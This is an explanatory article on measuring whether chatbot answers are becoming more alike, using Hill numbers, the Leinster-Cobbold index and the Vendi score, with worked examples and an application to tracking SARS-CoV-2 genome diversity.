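# Measuring whether chatbot text is growing more alike with similarity-weighted diversity scores

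## What it means for chatbot text to become more alike

In research on chatbots, homogenisation means a fall in the variety of texts across a population of users or models. A collection can lose variety even if each text is good, or better than the one it replaces. A similarity-weighted diversity score measures this variety from how common each item is and how alike the items are. Researchers have used such scores to track the diversity of circulating viruses week by week. They could in principle use the same scores to track the diversity of the answers that hundreds of millions of people now get from a few chatbots. They would first have to decide which texts to include and what counts as alike.

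### How a chatbot draws an answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given a question, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. As *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, this loop continues until the model produces a special end token or the text reaches a maximum length.

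The random choice of each token is the main reason the same question gets different answers on different runs. An early difference can affect the rest of the answer, because every later token depends on the ones before it. An answer that opens by calling time a thief will probably go on to mention stolen hours, while one that opens with a river will probably mention currents.

A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. The rule, in the form that *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives, is to raise each probability to the power 1/t, where t is the temperature, and then rescale so that the total is one again:

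$$p_t(x) = \frac{p(x)^{1/t}}{\sum_y p(y)^{1/t}}$$

Suppose a model is asked to name a tree and assigns probabilities of 0.6 to oak, 0.3 to maple and 0.1 to baobab. At a temperature of t = 1, these probabilities stay the same, so about a hundred of every thousand people who ask get baobab. At t = 0.5, oak rises to 0.78 and baobab falls to 0.02, so only about twenty do. At t = 2, the probabilities are 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As t approaches zero, everyone gets oak. Many services also discard unlikely tokens before sampling. "Top-p" sampling at 0.9 keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 90 percent, which at t = 1 excludes baobab.

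At temperature zero, a chatbot's answers to the same prompt should be identical, but in practice they often differ. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this mostly to changes in server load. Servers process requests in batches whose size depends on load, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors.

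Outside researchers often cannot control the temperature. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 requests for a one-word answer, such as "Name a tree", up to eight times each. When Parikh repeated the test at temperature zero, 47 models ignored the setting, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on. Of 25 models that let users turn off the reasoning before an answer, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on. The spread a researcher measures therefore depends on how the provider serves the model as well as on the model itself.

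### Whose answers

Repeated answers from one model show how much variety a person could get by asking again, and answers from different models show how much they would gain by switching chatbots. The variety across all the answers people receive also depends on how many people use each model and what they ask, so neither comparison measures it.

Variety within a model and variety across models can change separately. In Parikh's data, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered "gouda" all eight times it was asked for a cheese. The model showed no variety of its own, but it added variety to a pool in which other models favour cheddar. One version of DeepSeek's V3 model gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories, while its successor did so in only 7. Answers pooled from all 105 models were still concentrated, with oak making up 95 percent of the answers for a tree and "serendipity" 46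 percent of the answers when models were asked to pick a word. Parikh interprets this to mean that someone who consults three assistants is drawing three times from nearly the same distribution.

The answers people receive can become more alike even if no model changes, because more people may start using the same chatbot. Suppose ten chatbots each always name a different tree. If they have equal numbers of users, each tree reaches a tenth of users. If one chatbot then takes 91 percent of users and the others keep 1 percent each, 91 percent of users get the same tree. Parikh's panel gives every model about the same weight regardless of popularity, so it reflects the answers available more than the answers people receive. Weighting by use would probably make the answers look more uniform, since those from the 87 major-lab models were more concentrated than those from the 18 small, persona-tuned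 and search models. The most common answer had an average share of 64 percent in the larger group and 56 percent in the smaller.

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) distinguishes sameness in what people write with a chatbot's help from sameness within and across models. People may rewrite a chatbot's answers or ignore them, so if the answers grow more alike, people's writing may not do so to the same extent.

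### What can narrow

Similarity in phrasing is the easiest kind to see. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected real open-ended requests to chatbots, including one for a motto for a social media page about success, wealth and self-help. Many wordings would do, but two of Alibaba's Qwen models returned the same motto word for word.

Opinions and factual claims can become more alike even when the wording stays varied. Two answers to "Should a city close its centre to cars?" might share almost no phrases but both recommend closure for the same reasons. Answers to a factual question such as "Why is Isaac Newton famous?" may all be correct, yet all mention gravity and leave out optics.

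Solutions are ways of getting something done. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of designing a room for comfort and minimal energy consumption. One answer might rely on thick walls and shade, another on a heat pump. Even a problem with a single result can have several solutions in this sense. For example, one can find that 196 has nine divisors by listing them, or by factorising 196 into 2² × 7² and multiplying 3 by 3.

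Texts can become more alike in style while remaining about as varied in meaning. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had language models polish human-written texts. The variance of a writing-complexity score fell by 21 to 50 percent, depending on the dataset and model. The meaning changed little, with 87 percent of the rewrites scoring above 0.95 for similarity in meaning to their originals, on a scale with a maximum of 1. A diversity score based on style would fall markedly for these texts, but one based on general meaning would probably fall very little.

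### Embeddings and cosine similarity

That measure of meaning uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often more than a thousand, that a model uses to represent a text. A good embedding model gives similar lists to texts with related meanings, even if they have almost no words in common, such as "The film bored me" and "I found the movie dull."

Cosine similarity is the usual way to compare two such lists. It treats each as an arrow from a common origin and takes the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

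$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of the lists' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the arrows' lengths. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives 24 / 25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the products cancel and the similarity is 0. Similarity can also be negative, though it is seldom strongly negative for texts.

The result takes some experience to interpret because it is not a percentage of shared content. Jiang and colleagues drew 50 answers per question from each of 25 models. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to one question was above 0.8. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Answers to unrelated questions scored only 0.1 to 0.2, which makes answers that score 0.8 seem nearly identical.

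*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed answers from 43 of the models in the original study. It examined pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor for time. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them scored above 0.8. Sharing a topic, a language and an approximate length therefore accounts for much of the rise in similarity from 0.1. Some convergence remained under this stricter comparison, because the same-question pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs.

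### Why narrowing could matter

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, make the broadest case for concern. They argue that groups solve problems and adapt better when their members differ in language, perspective and ways of reasoning. Language models learn to predict likely continuations from text in which some languages and cultures are heavily overrepresented, so their output leans towards common patterns, which are close to the norms of well-off English speakers. A few commercial platforms then show the same suggestions to millions of people. The cycle repeats when users absorb the style and framing and their writing becomes training text for later models.

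Learning to predict text does not necessarily narrow a model's answers. A model that had learned the frequencies in its training text exactly, and sampled at temperature 1, would give rare answers as often as they occur there. Parikh estimated that if answers were drawn in proportion to word frequency, the panel's favourite would make up 12 percent of them on average, compared with the 63 percent observed. Word frequency is only a rough proxy for what people say when asked to name a tree, but the gap is large. Much of the concentration seems to come later, when developers train the model on example conversations. In the open model OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers matching the panel's favourite rose from 23 to 54 percent at that stage, though part of the increase came from the model learning to answer questions at all. If so, the amount of narrowing depends on choices developers make for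 each release, and it could fall as well as rise.

Experiments give some support to the absorption step. The review describes one in which people wrote with a model biased towards one view, and their survey answers afterwards shifted towards that view. In another, Indian participants who used a model to help them write about subjects such as food produced essays more like those of Americans. Sourati and colleagues list the long-term effects among the open questions because of a lack of studies that follow people over time.

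Switching chatbots gives a user less new material than the choice of brands suggests. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave 102 people and 22 models standard creativity tests, such as listing unusual uses for a fork. Individually, the models matched or beat the people on originality, but their answers were far more alike than the people's, even when the comparison kept only one model from each of seven developers.

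Similarity between answers is often harmless. A sum has one right answer, and so does Jain and colleagues' question about the largest Spanish-speaking country, whereas "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many. If older chatbots gave five different wrong totals for a sum and newer ones all give the right total, diversity has fallen but the answers have improved. A falling score is a problem only for questions where different answers are useful to people.

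### Why a snapshot is not enough

The 95 percent figure for oak measures concentration at one moment. Calling it narrowing requires an earlier measurement or a reference for how much variety to expect.

When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the 750 answers used a river. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may have lost variety or may be faithfully reproducing a human favourite. Only people's answers to the same request could show which. Schaeffer and colleagues collected some in a small pilot but did not use them because they suspected that most came from language models.

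Parikh compared the models' one-word answers with norms that psychologists had gathered from American undergraduates around 2004. Oak was the first answer for 31 percent of those students. Across 20 shared categories, the most common answer's share averaged 69 percent among models and 36 percent among students, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the categories. The students' answers were more concentrated for "country", because 66 percent of them named the United States and the models almost never did. The comparison is loose because the students were listing as many examples as they could and were a narrow group. A broader sample would probably have given more varied answers, which would widen the gap.

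Another possible reference is the base model, the network before developers train it to behave as an assistant. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) makes this comparison using questions about climate change and finds that the base models had the most diverse keyword vocabulary. The comparison isolates the effect of the later training but reveals little about what the public has lost, since few people ever got their answers from base models.

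A comparison over time requires asking the same questions in the same way on two or more dates. Its result can differ sharply from a comparison with people. In Parikh's study, the models were far more uniform than the students. But when Parikh repeated 31 of the requests after about three months, the answers of the 41 models still in service had changed no more than they would from chance resampling, so the models were not becoming more uniform over that short period.

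## How the scores are calculated

Suppose ten people ask a chatbot for a metaphor for time. Six get a river, three get a stream and one gets a thief. Suppose also that similarity is rated from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same). The river and the stream are rated 0.8 because they are nearly the same idea, and the thief is rated 0 against both.

The simplest measure of variety is the number of kinds, which is three. It would still be three if eight people got the river and one person got each of the others, or if a spider replaced the stream, because the count doesn't reflect how common each kind is or how similar the kinds are. Ecologists faced both problems when they counted species, and their formulas account first for uneven numbers and then for similarity.

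### Hill numbers

The abundance of kind *i*, written $p_i$, is its share of all the answers. Here the abundances are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Nunes, Alda and colleagues (2020), in *Representational Rényi Heterogeneity*, derive the standard measure by drawing items at random. If we draw one of the ten answers, put it back and draw again, the chance of getting the same kind twice is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 0.46. With *n* equally common kinds, the chance would be 1/*n*. The two chances are equal when *n* is 1/0.46, so by this test the ten answers are as varied as 2.17 equally common kinds. With three draws, the chance that all match is 0.244 for the ten answers and 1/*n*² for *n* equally common kinds, so the equivalent number of kinds is 2.02.

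Extending this to *q* draws gives the Hill number of order *q*, named after the ecologist M. O. Hill:

$$D_q = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{S} p_i^{\,q}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-q}}$$

*S* is the number of kinds. The formula also works for values of *q* that make no sense as a number of draws. At *q* = 0, every term in the sum is 1, so the result is a plain count of the kinds, 3. At *q* = 1, the exponent would require dividing by zero, but the results for nearby values settle on a limit:

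$$D_1 = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{S} p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

The expression in brackets is the Shannon entropy, which measures the average surprise at learning the kind of a randomly drawn item. Its exponential is the Hill-Shannon diversity. For the metaphors, the entropy is 0.898 and the Hill-Shannon diversity is 2.45. As *q* grows without limit, the Hill number approaches one divided by the largest abundance, here 1/0.6, or 1.67.

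The order therefore determines how much the lone thief affects the score. At *q* = 0, it counts as much as the river. At *q* = 2, it contributes 0.01 to a sum of 0.46, and at infinite order it has no effect.

### Why the result should be an effective number

A Hill number is an effective number, meaning the number of equally common, completely different kinds that would give the same score. Jost argues in *Entropy and diversity* that entropies are not diversities and that researchers should convert them into this form. Suppose a chatbot used to give 1,000 equally common answers to a question and now gives 100. Every Hill number falls by 90 percent. The Shannon entropy falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. The chance that two users get different answers falls by less than 1 percent, from 0.999 to 0.99. All three figures are correct, but only the fall in the Hill numbers matches what most people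 would mean by losing nine tenths of the variety.

In *Measuring diversity*, Leinster and Cobbold list the properties that a good measure should have. One is replication, which means that pooling collections of equal size and equal diversity that have nothing in common should multiply the score by the number of collections. Suppose ten more people ask for a metaphor for love, and six get a rose, three a tulip and one an anchor. If a rose is as similar to a tulip as a river is to a stream, and nothing in one set resembles anything in the other, the twenty answers should have exactly twice the score of the first ten.

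A diversity score should also stay the same when one kind is split into identical kinds. Hill numbers lack this property, so they can rise when a researcher sorts too finely. Leinster and Cobbold imagine a community with abundances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the same as in the metaphor example, in which biologists reclassify the most common species as two species of equal abundance. The Hill number of infinite order doubles from 1.67 to 3.33, although the organisms are the same.

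This problem is acute for long chatbot answers, because hardly any two are the same word for word. If each of ten paragraphs counts as its own kind, every Hill number is 10, whatever the paragraphs say. *Which Similarity-Sensitive Entropy (S-entropy)?* (Nguyen, Couch and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about collections of images. Two collections of the same size with no repeats have equal Hill numbers, even if one contains only pictures of cats.

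### The Leinster-Cobbold index

Leinster and Cobbold replace the abundance of each kind with the abundance of everything that resembles it. Let $Z_{ij}$ be the similarity between kinds *i* and *j*, with $Z_{ii} = 1$. For each kind, calculate

$$(Zp)_i = \sum_{j=1}^{S} Z_{ij}\, p_j$$

A kind's ordinariness is the average similarity between an answer of that kind and an answer drawn at random. The river's ordinariness is 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.84. The stream's is 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.78, although only three people got a stream. The thief's is still 0.1.

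The sum in the Hill number is the same as $\sum p_i \, p_i^{\,q-1}$, an average of abundances raised to the power *q* − 1. Putting ordinariness in place of the second abundance gives the Leinster-Cobbold index:

$$D_q^Z = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{S} p_i\,(Zp)_i^{\,q-1}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-q}}$$

At *q* = 1, the limit is $\exp\left(-\sum p_i \ln (Zp)_i\right)$, which is 1.51 for the metaphors. At *q* = 2, the sum is 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.3 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.748, so the index is 1/0.748, or 1.34. The corresponding Hill numbers were 2.45 and 2.17.

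The source of the difference is easiest to see at *q* = 0, where the index is the sum of each kind's abundance divided by its ordinariness. The river contributes 0.71, the stream 0.38 and the thief 1, for a total of 2.10. The river and the stream together count as about 1.1 kinds, while the thief counts as one full kind because nothing else resembles it.

The index also changes little when a species is split into two very similar ones. If the two new species have a similarity of 1, the value does not change. If they have a similarity of 0.9, the value at infinite order rises from 1.67 to 1.75, rather than to the 3.33 it would reach if they were treated as completely different.

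A researcher therefore does not have to sort answers into kinds. They can give each of the ten answers an abundance of 0.1, set the similarity between any two river answers to 1, and get the same 1.51 and 1.34. The formula needs only a similarity for every pair of texts. Leinster and Cobbold used it this way for gut microbes, which biologists have only partly divided into species.

Accounting for similarity can lower the diversity value but never raise it. Each answer is fully similar to its own kind, so a kind's ordinariness is at least as large as its abundance, and greater ordinariness means less diversity. Chen and Grinfeld (2022), in *Decomposition of the Leinster-Cobbold Diversity Index*, say that when similarities are taken from a family tree of species, the index is below the Hill number of the same order whenever any two kinds are at all similar. Liu, Janowicz and Karimi (2026),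 in *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation*, mistakenly state that the Hill number is always the smaller of the two. Their own results contradict this, because their Leinster-Cobbold values stay below 3.5 while their Hill numbers reach 6.

### Mean pairwise distance

At *q* = 2, the Leinster-Cobbold index is one divided by the average similarity of two answers drawn at random:

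$$D_2^Z = \frac{1}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} p_i\, Z_{ij}\, p_j}$$

This connects the Leinster-Cobbold index to the average distance or similarity between pairs, a measure that language researchers already use widely. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) examined 188 papers that measured diversity. Of these, 52 averaged distances or similarities over pairs, and only simple counts of kinds were more common, with 78. The survey found no measure that explicitly combined the abundances of categories with the distances between them, which is what the Leinster-Cobbold index does.

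For *n* texts, with $k(x_i, x_j)$ as the similarity between texts $x_i$ and $x_j$, the mean pairwise distance is

$$\bar d = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \bigl(1 - k(x_i, x_j)\bigr)$$

The ten metaphors form 45 pairs. Of these, 18 pair a river with a stream, at a distance of 0.2, and 9 pair the thief with something else, at a distance of 1. The remaining 18 are exact matches, at a distance of 0. The mean distance is 12.6/45, or 0.28. The Leinster-Cobbold index uses a different average because two random draws can pick the same answer twice. Including those self-pairs lowers the mean distance to 0.252, which is 1 − 0.748. The difference shrinks as the sample grows.

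Mean distance and the index at *q* = 2 always rank collections in the same order if they treat self-pairs the same way, but the size of the gap between collections can differ. When the number of equally common, wholly different kinds goes from two to four, the mean distance (with self-pairs) rises from 0.5 to 0.75. When it goes from 50 to 100, the distance rises only from 0.98 to 0.99. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) criticises average similarity for this loss of sensitivity. The index avoids the problem because it is the inverse of average similarity, so it doubles in both cases.

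Taking the inverse also converts published average similarities into effective numbers of answers, which are easier to interpret. Jiang and colleagues usually found an average similarity above 0.8 among one model's answers, which corresponds to fewer than 1.25 effective answers. Answers to unrelated questions have a baseline similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, which would by itself cap the score at 5 to 10, however many questions the sample included.

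Friedman and Dieng have another objection to the Leinster-Cobbold index, which the inverse does not fix. Suppose a similarity function gives half a point for the same image and half a point for the same mood. One chatbot gives four people a sad river, a cheerful river, a sad thief and a cheerful thief. Another gives two people a sad river and two people a cheerful thief. Most people would say the first chatbot's answers are more varied, but the index is exactly 2 for both sets at every order, because every answer has an average similarity of 0.5 to its whole set.

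### The Vendi score

The Vendi score can distinguish these two sets. It starts from a table *K* with a row and a column for every text, where each entry is the similarity between two texts. Dividing the table by the number of texts, *n*, gives a new table with eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_n$.

Eigenvalues come from a standard way of breaking a table of this type into separate patterns that do not overlap. Each eigenvalue gives the weight of one pattern. After the division by *n*, the weights add up to 1, so they can take the place of abundances in the Hill number:

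$$VS_q = \left(\sum_{i} \lambda_i^{\,q}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-q}}, \qquad VS_1 = \exp\left(-\sum_{i} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

Friedman and Dieng introduced the Vendi score for *q* = 1. Pasarkar and Dieng (2024) extended it to other values of *q* in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*. They also proved that when different kinds have no similarity to each other, the non-zero eigenvalues are the abundances, so the Vendi score equals the Hill number.

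The table for the metaphors has ten rows and ten columns. Seven of its eigenvalues are zero, because repeated answers add no new pattern. The thief resembles nothing else, so its eigenvalue is its abundance, 0.1. For two kinds that resemble each other but nothing else, with abundances *a* and *b* and similarity *s*, the eigenvalues are

$$\lambda = \frac{a+b}{2} \pm \sqrt{\left(\frac{a-b}{2}\right)^2 + s^2 ab}$$

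If *s* were 0, the formula would return the river's 0.6 and the stream's 0.3. With *s* at 0.8, it gives 0.82 and 0.08. The larger value roughly represents flowing water in general, and the smaller one what distinguishes a stream from a river. Putting 0.82, 0.08 and 0.10 into the Hill formula gives a Vendi score of 1.81 at *q* = 1 and 1.45 at *q* = 2.

Both scores are lower than the Hill numbers, because the formula takes account of the similarity between river and stream. They are higher than the Leinster-Cobbold values of 1.51 and 1.34 because it gives that similarity less weight. At *q* = 2, the difference is easy to state exactly. The squares of the eigenvalues add up to the average squared similarity, so

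$$VS_2 = \frac{n^2}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} k(x_i, x_j)^2}$$

Squaring the similarities leaves 0 and 1 unchanged but turns 0.8 into 0.64, which lowers the average from 0.748 to 0.690. The Vendi score at *q* = 2 therefore equals the Leinster-Cobbold index with the similarity between river and stream set to 0.64.

For the sad and cheerful metaphors, the Vendi score at *q* = 1 is 2.83 for the set of four different answers and 2 for the set of two repeated answers. In the first set, image and mood vary independently, so both add diversity. In the second, the image determines the mood, so mood adds no further diversity.

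The Vendi score also detects duplicates better than average distance does. Friedman and Dieng compared programs that generate molecules, using 2,500 molecules from each. One, a hidden Markov model, ranked among the most diverse by average distance but last by Vendi score. It had produced clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules, but the average similarity was low because the clusters had little in common. The Leinster-Cobbold index at *q* = 2 would also have ranked this program highly, since it depends on the same average. Both average-based measures could likewise give a high diversity score to a chatbot that recycles a few dozen stock answers.

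A drawback of the Vendi score is that small differences between answers can add up to a large score. Suppose every pair among 50 answers has a similarity of 0.7. The Leinster-Cobbold index is 1.42 at every order, while the Vendi score at *q* = 1 is 5.75. One eigenvalue, 0.706, represents what the answers share, and the other 49, each 0.006, represent their individual differences. With 500 such answers, the Vendi score would be 11.8, while the Leinster-Cobbold index would barely change. Which score is the better description depends on whether the individual differences matter to the people who receive the answers. If they are only changes of wording, 1.4 seems closer to the truth.

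### Why to plot a profile

The scores for the metaphors depend heavily on the order:

| Score | q = 0 | q = 1 | q = 2 | q = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill number | 3 | 2.45 | 2.17 | 1.67 |
| Leinster-Cobbold index | 2.10 | 1.51 | 1.34 | 1.19 |
| Vendi score | 3 | 1.81 | 1.45 | 1.22 |

The Vendi score returns to 3 at *q* = 0 because it counts every non-zero eigenvalue as one, however small. In real text, nearly every answer is slightly different, so the score at *q* = 0 would be close to the number of answers (or the length of the embedding, if that is smaller) and would be of little use for measuring their diversity.

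Suppose the chatbot's next release gives five people a river and five a thief. The two kinds are equally frequent and completely dissimilar, so all three scores are 2 at every order. Whether variety has fallen depends on the score and the order. At *q* = 1, the Hill number has fallen from 2.45 to 2, while the Leinster-Cobbold index has risen from 1.51 to 2. However, the Hill number has risen at infinite order, and the Leinster-Cobbold index has fallen slightly at *q* = 0. The new release has lost the stream, which added little variety, and gives many more people a thief.

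Leinster and Cobbold therefore recommend plotting the score against *q*, a graph they call a diversity profile. If one profile lies entirely above another, the first collection is more diverse under that similarity function, however much weight rare items get. If the profiles cross, where they cross shows how the collections differ. Their data on a Caribbean coral reef show three fewer species in 2005 than in 1996. But for every *q* of 1 or more, the reef had become more diverse, by two to three effective species, because the remaining corals were spread more evenly among species. Profiles often cross, as they did for at least 53 of 120 pairs of sites on the Norwegian seabed.

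Accounting for similarity can also reverse which of two communities scores as more diverse. When Leinster and Cobbold treated all species as completely different, one group of butterflies in an Ecuadorian forest was at least as diverse in the canopy as in the undergrowth at every order. When they gave species of the same genus a similarity of 0.5, the undergrowth was more diverse for orders above about 1. Most of the canopy butterflies belonged to a single genus.

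Accounting for similarity also changed the ranking in a test of AI-generated pictures. Liu and colleagues asked several OpenAI image models for a picture of Vienna 30 times each and recorded the main landmark. For orders above about 1, the oldest model, DALL·E 2, had the highest Hill numbers. When they included the similarity between types of landmark, such as two churches, the newest model in the test, GPT Image 1.5, scored highest for orders above about 1.5. With 30 pictures per model, differences of this size could easily be due to chance, but they show how much a ranking can depend on the order and on whether similarity is included.

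Leinster and Cobbold note that a profile tends to drop steeply between orders 0 and 1 and level off soon after 2, so values at 0, 1, 2 and infinity are usually enough to show its shape. For Vendi scores, Pasarkar and Dieng recommend orders between 0.1 and 0.5 to measure diversity and infinite order to detect duplicates. In one of their examples, four kinds with very unequal abundances scored only about 3 at *q* = 1. Low orders are suited to checking whether unusual answers are disappearing, though a small sample is most likely to miss those answers. Higher orders better reflect what most users receive.

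### Choosing between the two indices

Nguyen and colleagues compared the Leinster-Cobbold index with the Vendi score on 53 datasets, 22 of images and 31 of tables. In a sample of 10,000 handwritten digits, the Leinster-Cobbold index at *q* = 1 was 12.5 and the Vendi score was 95.9. There are ten digits, and a clustering program found six groups, so the Leinster-Cobbold index is much closer to the number of different things a person would see in the collection. Nguyen and colleagues interpret the Vendi score as the number of basic patterns one would have to mix to reproduce the images.

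The Vendi score was never lower than the other measure. A proof shows that this always holds at orders 2, 3 and infinity, provided that similarities lie between 0 and 1 and no eigenvalue is negative. A computer search of about 4,000 cases found no exception at other orders. The two measures differed in level but mostly ranked the datasets alike, with a squared correlation of 1.00 for images and 0.90 for tables. This is mildly reassuring for tracking chatbots over time, since a change large enough to matter would probably show up in both measures, but none of the datasets consisted of text.

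The agreement also depended on how they turned distances into similarities. They used the rule

$$Z_{ij} = e^{-u\,d_{ij}}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two items and *u* is a scale that the researcher picks. If *u* is tiny, all items look the same and both scores approach 1. If it is huge, all items look different and both scores approach the number of items. In between, the squared correlation for tables fell as low as 0.68. Nunes and colleagues object that the Leinster-Cobbold index is particularly sensitive to this scale and that it is unclear how anyone should validate the choice. The Vendi score does not escape the problem. Doubling *u* squares every similarity, so at *q* = 2 switching from the Leinster-Cobbold index to the Vendi score has exactly the same effect as doubling *u*.

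Nguyen and colleagues recommend the Leinster-Cobbold index by default, and the Vendi score when it makes sense to treat the items as mixtures of more basic elements or when the system is quantum-mechanical. Their practical reasons for the default include its speed and its framework's existing method for dividing diversity into parts within and between groups.

They also point out that the Vendi score needs a similarity table without negative eigenvalues, which not every reasonable similarity function provides. Suppose a human judge decides that answers A and B make the same point, as do B and C, but that A and C make different points. With 1 for "same" and 0 for "different", one eigenvalue is negative and cannot serve as an abundance. The Leinster-Cobbold index can still be calculated, and at *q* = 2 it is 9/7, or about 1.29. Cosine similarity never produces negative eigenvalues, but the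 similarities themselves can be negative. The Leinster-Cobbold index assumes values from 0 to 1, while the Vendi score at *q* = 2 squares them, so −0.3 counts as much as 0.3.

Most of these comparisons come from people with a stake in the outcome. Friedman, Pasarkar and Dieng developed the Vendi scores. Several of the researchers who favour the Leinster-Cobbold index also produce *sentropy* (Nguyen, Arora and colleagues, 2023), a software package for calculating it, which now computes Vendi scores too. Nunes and colleagues belong to neither group but propose their own measure. The mathematical results do not depend on who proved them, but the recommendations are more open to doubt because each group chose examples that suit its own measure: duplicated molecules and independent features for the Vendi score, and recognisable digits for the Leinster-Cobbold index.

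For chatbot answers, the Leinster-Cobbold index seems the better main score when the question is how many distinct ideas people receive, because it stays low when answers differ only in small details. The Vendi score is useful alongside it because it can reveal stock answers and features that have started to vary together. Suppose that in a later release, sad rivers and cheerful thieves replace the other two combinations. The Leinster-Cobbold index would stay at 2, while the Vendi score would fall.

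## How the scores follow circulating viruses

The genome of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, is a string of about 30,000 letters in a four-letter alphabet. Copying errors, called mutations, replace, add or delete letters, so the genomes of the viruses circulating in a country are like a collection of very similar texts. Laboratories read and dated millions of these genomes during the pandemic. Nielsen, Pasarkar and colleagues (2025) tracked the Vendi score of British genomes over time in *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology*. Two members of the team, Pasarkar and Dieng, helped develop the score and so have a stake in it.

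### From genomes to a weekly score

Nielsen and colleagues took the genomes from a one-week window, compared every pair and filled a table with the similarities

$$K_{ij} = 1 - \frac{d_{ij}}{L}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the number of mismatched letters, including insertions and deletions, and *L* is the length of the genome. The Vendi score of this table at *q* = 1 gave one point on their curve. They then moved the window forward by a day and repeated the calculation.

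British laboratories produced a few hundred genomes in some weeks and tens of thousands in others. A larger sample usually has a higher Vendi score even if the population has not changed, so the researchers scored subsets of 100 genomes. In weeks with enough genomes, they averaged the scores of several subsets.

With this similarity function, the scores at *q* = 1 are close to 1, and the useful information is in how far they exceed it. Two genomes that differ at 40 of 30,000 places have a similarity of 0.9987, so even an equal mixture of two major variants counts as barely more than one effective genome.

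### A spike, then a collapse

A variant is a group of viruses that share a set of mutations. While one variant dominates, its members gradually pick up different mutations and the score rises slowly, as it did in Britain from July to December 2021 under the Delta variant. If a very different variant then arrives, the score rises sharply because the sample now contains two genetically distant groups. Once the new variant has displaced the old one, the score falls steeply because the remaining genomes all descend from a recent ancestor and have had little time to diverge. In simulated outbreaks, diversity also depended strongly on how many people each infected person infects, so Nielsen and colleagues expect especially little variety within a fast-spreading variant.

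The more a new variant differs from earlier ones, the higher the spike. Some of the Omicron sub-variants that spread from about mid-2022 closely resembled their predecessors and produced no pronounced spike. A rising score can be the first stage of a takeover that ends with less variety, but a takeover by something similar to what came before may not raise the score.

### What low and high orders bring out

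A simplified example shows how the order *q* changes this picture. Suppose a sample contains 100 genomes of an old variant, and any two of them differ at 10 places. Identical copies of a new variant, which differs from every old genome at 40 places, gradually replace them. For genomes of 30,000 letters, the Vendi scores are:

| Share of new variant | q = 0.1 | q = 1 | q = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42.2 | 1.0045 | 1.00033 |
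| 10% | 38.4 | 1.0060 | 1.00051 |
| 50% | 20.8 | 1.0072 | 1.00075 |
| 90% | 4.6 | 1.0024 | 1.00024 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At *q* = 0.1, the score falls from the start. Each old genome has its own mutations, which add a tiny eigenvalue to the table, and a low order gives tiny eigenvalues a lot of weight. Each time a copy of the new variant replaces an old genome, one of these eigenvalues disappears. At infinite order, only the largest eigenvalue counts. It represents what all the genomes have in common, and it is smallest when the sample is split roughly evenly between two distant groups, so the score's excess over 1 more than doubles before it collapses. At *q* = 1, the peak is lower because the loss of the old genomes' individual mutations partly offsets the effect of the difference between the variants.

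The British data followed the same pattern. At *q* = 0.1, Nielsen and colleagues saw a clear drop in diversity as each new variant took over, but no sudden peaks when variants emerged. At high *q*, diversity spiked during the transitions. A low *q* is therefore better for detecting lost variety, and a high *q* for detecting the arrival of something very different.

### Tests against other measures

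Nielsen and colleagues also calculated Hill numbers, which require someone to sort the genomes into named groups. They used two standard naming schemes, the fine-grained Pango lineages and the coarser Nextstrain clades. The schemes gave different levels of diversity and different trends over time, partly because their naming rules differ. A Pango lineage can be defined by a single mutation if there is also evidence that it has spread to a new region, while Nextstrain's criteria for a clade include at least two months of circulation at a frequency above 20 percent. Hill numbers also showed little of the slow diversification within Delta, which was clear in the Vendi score.

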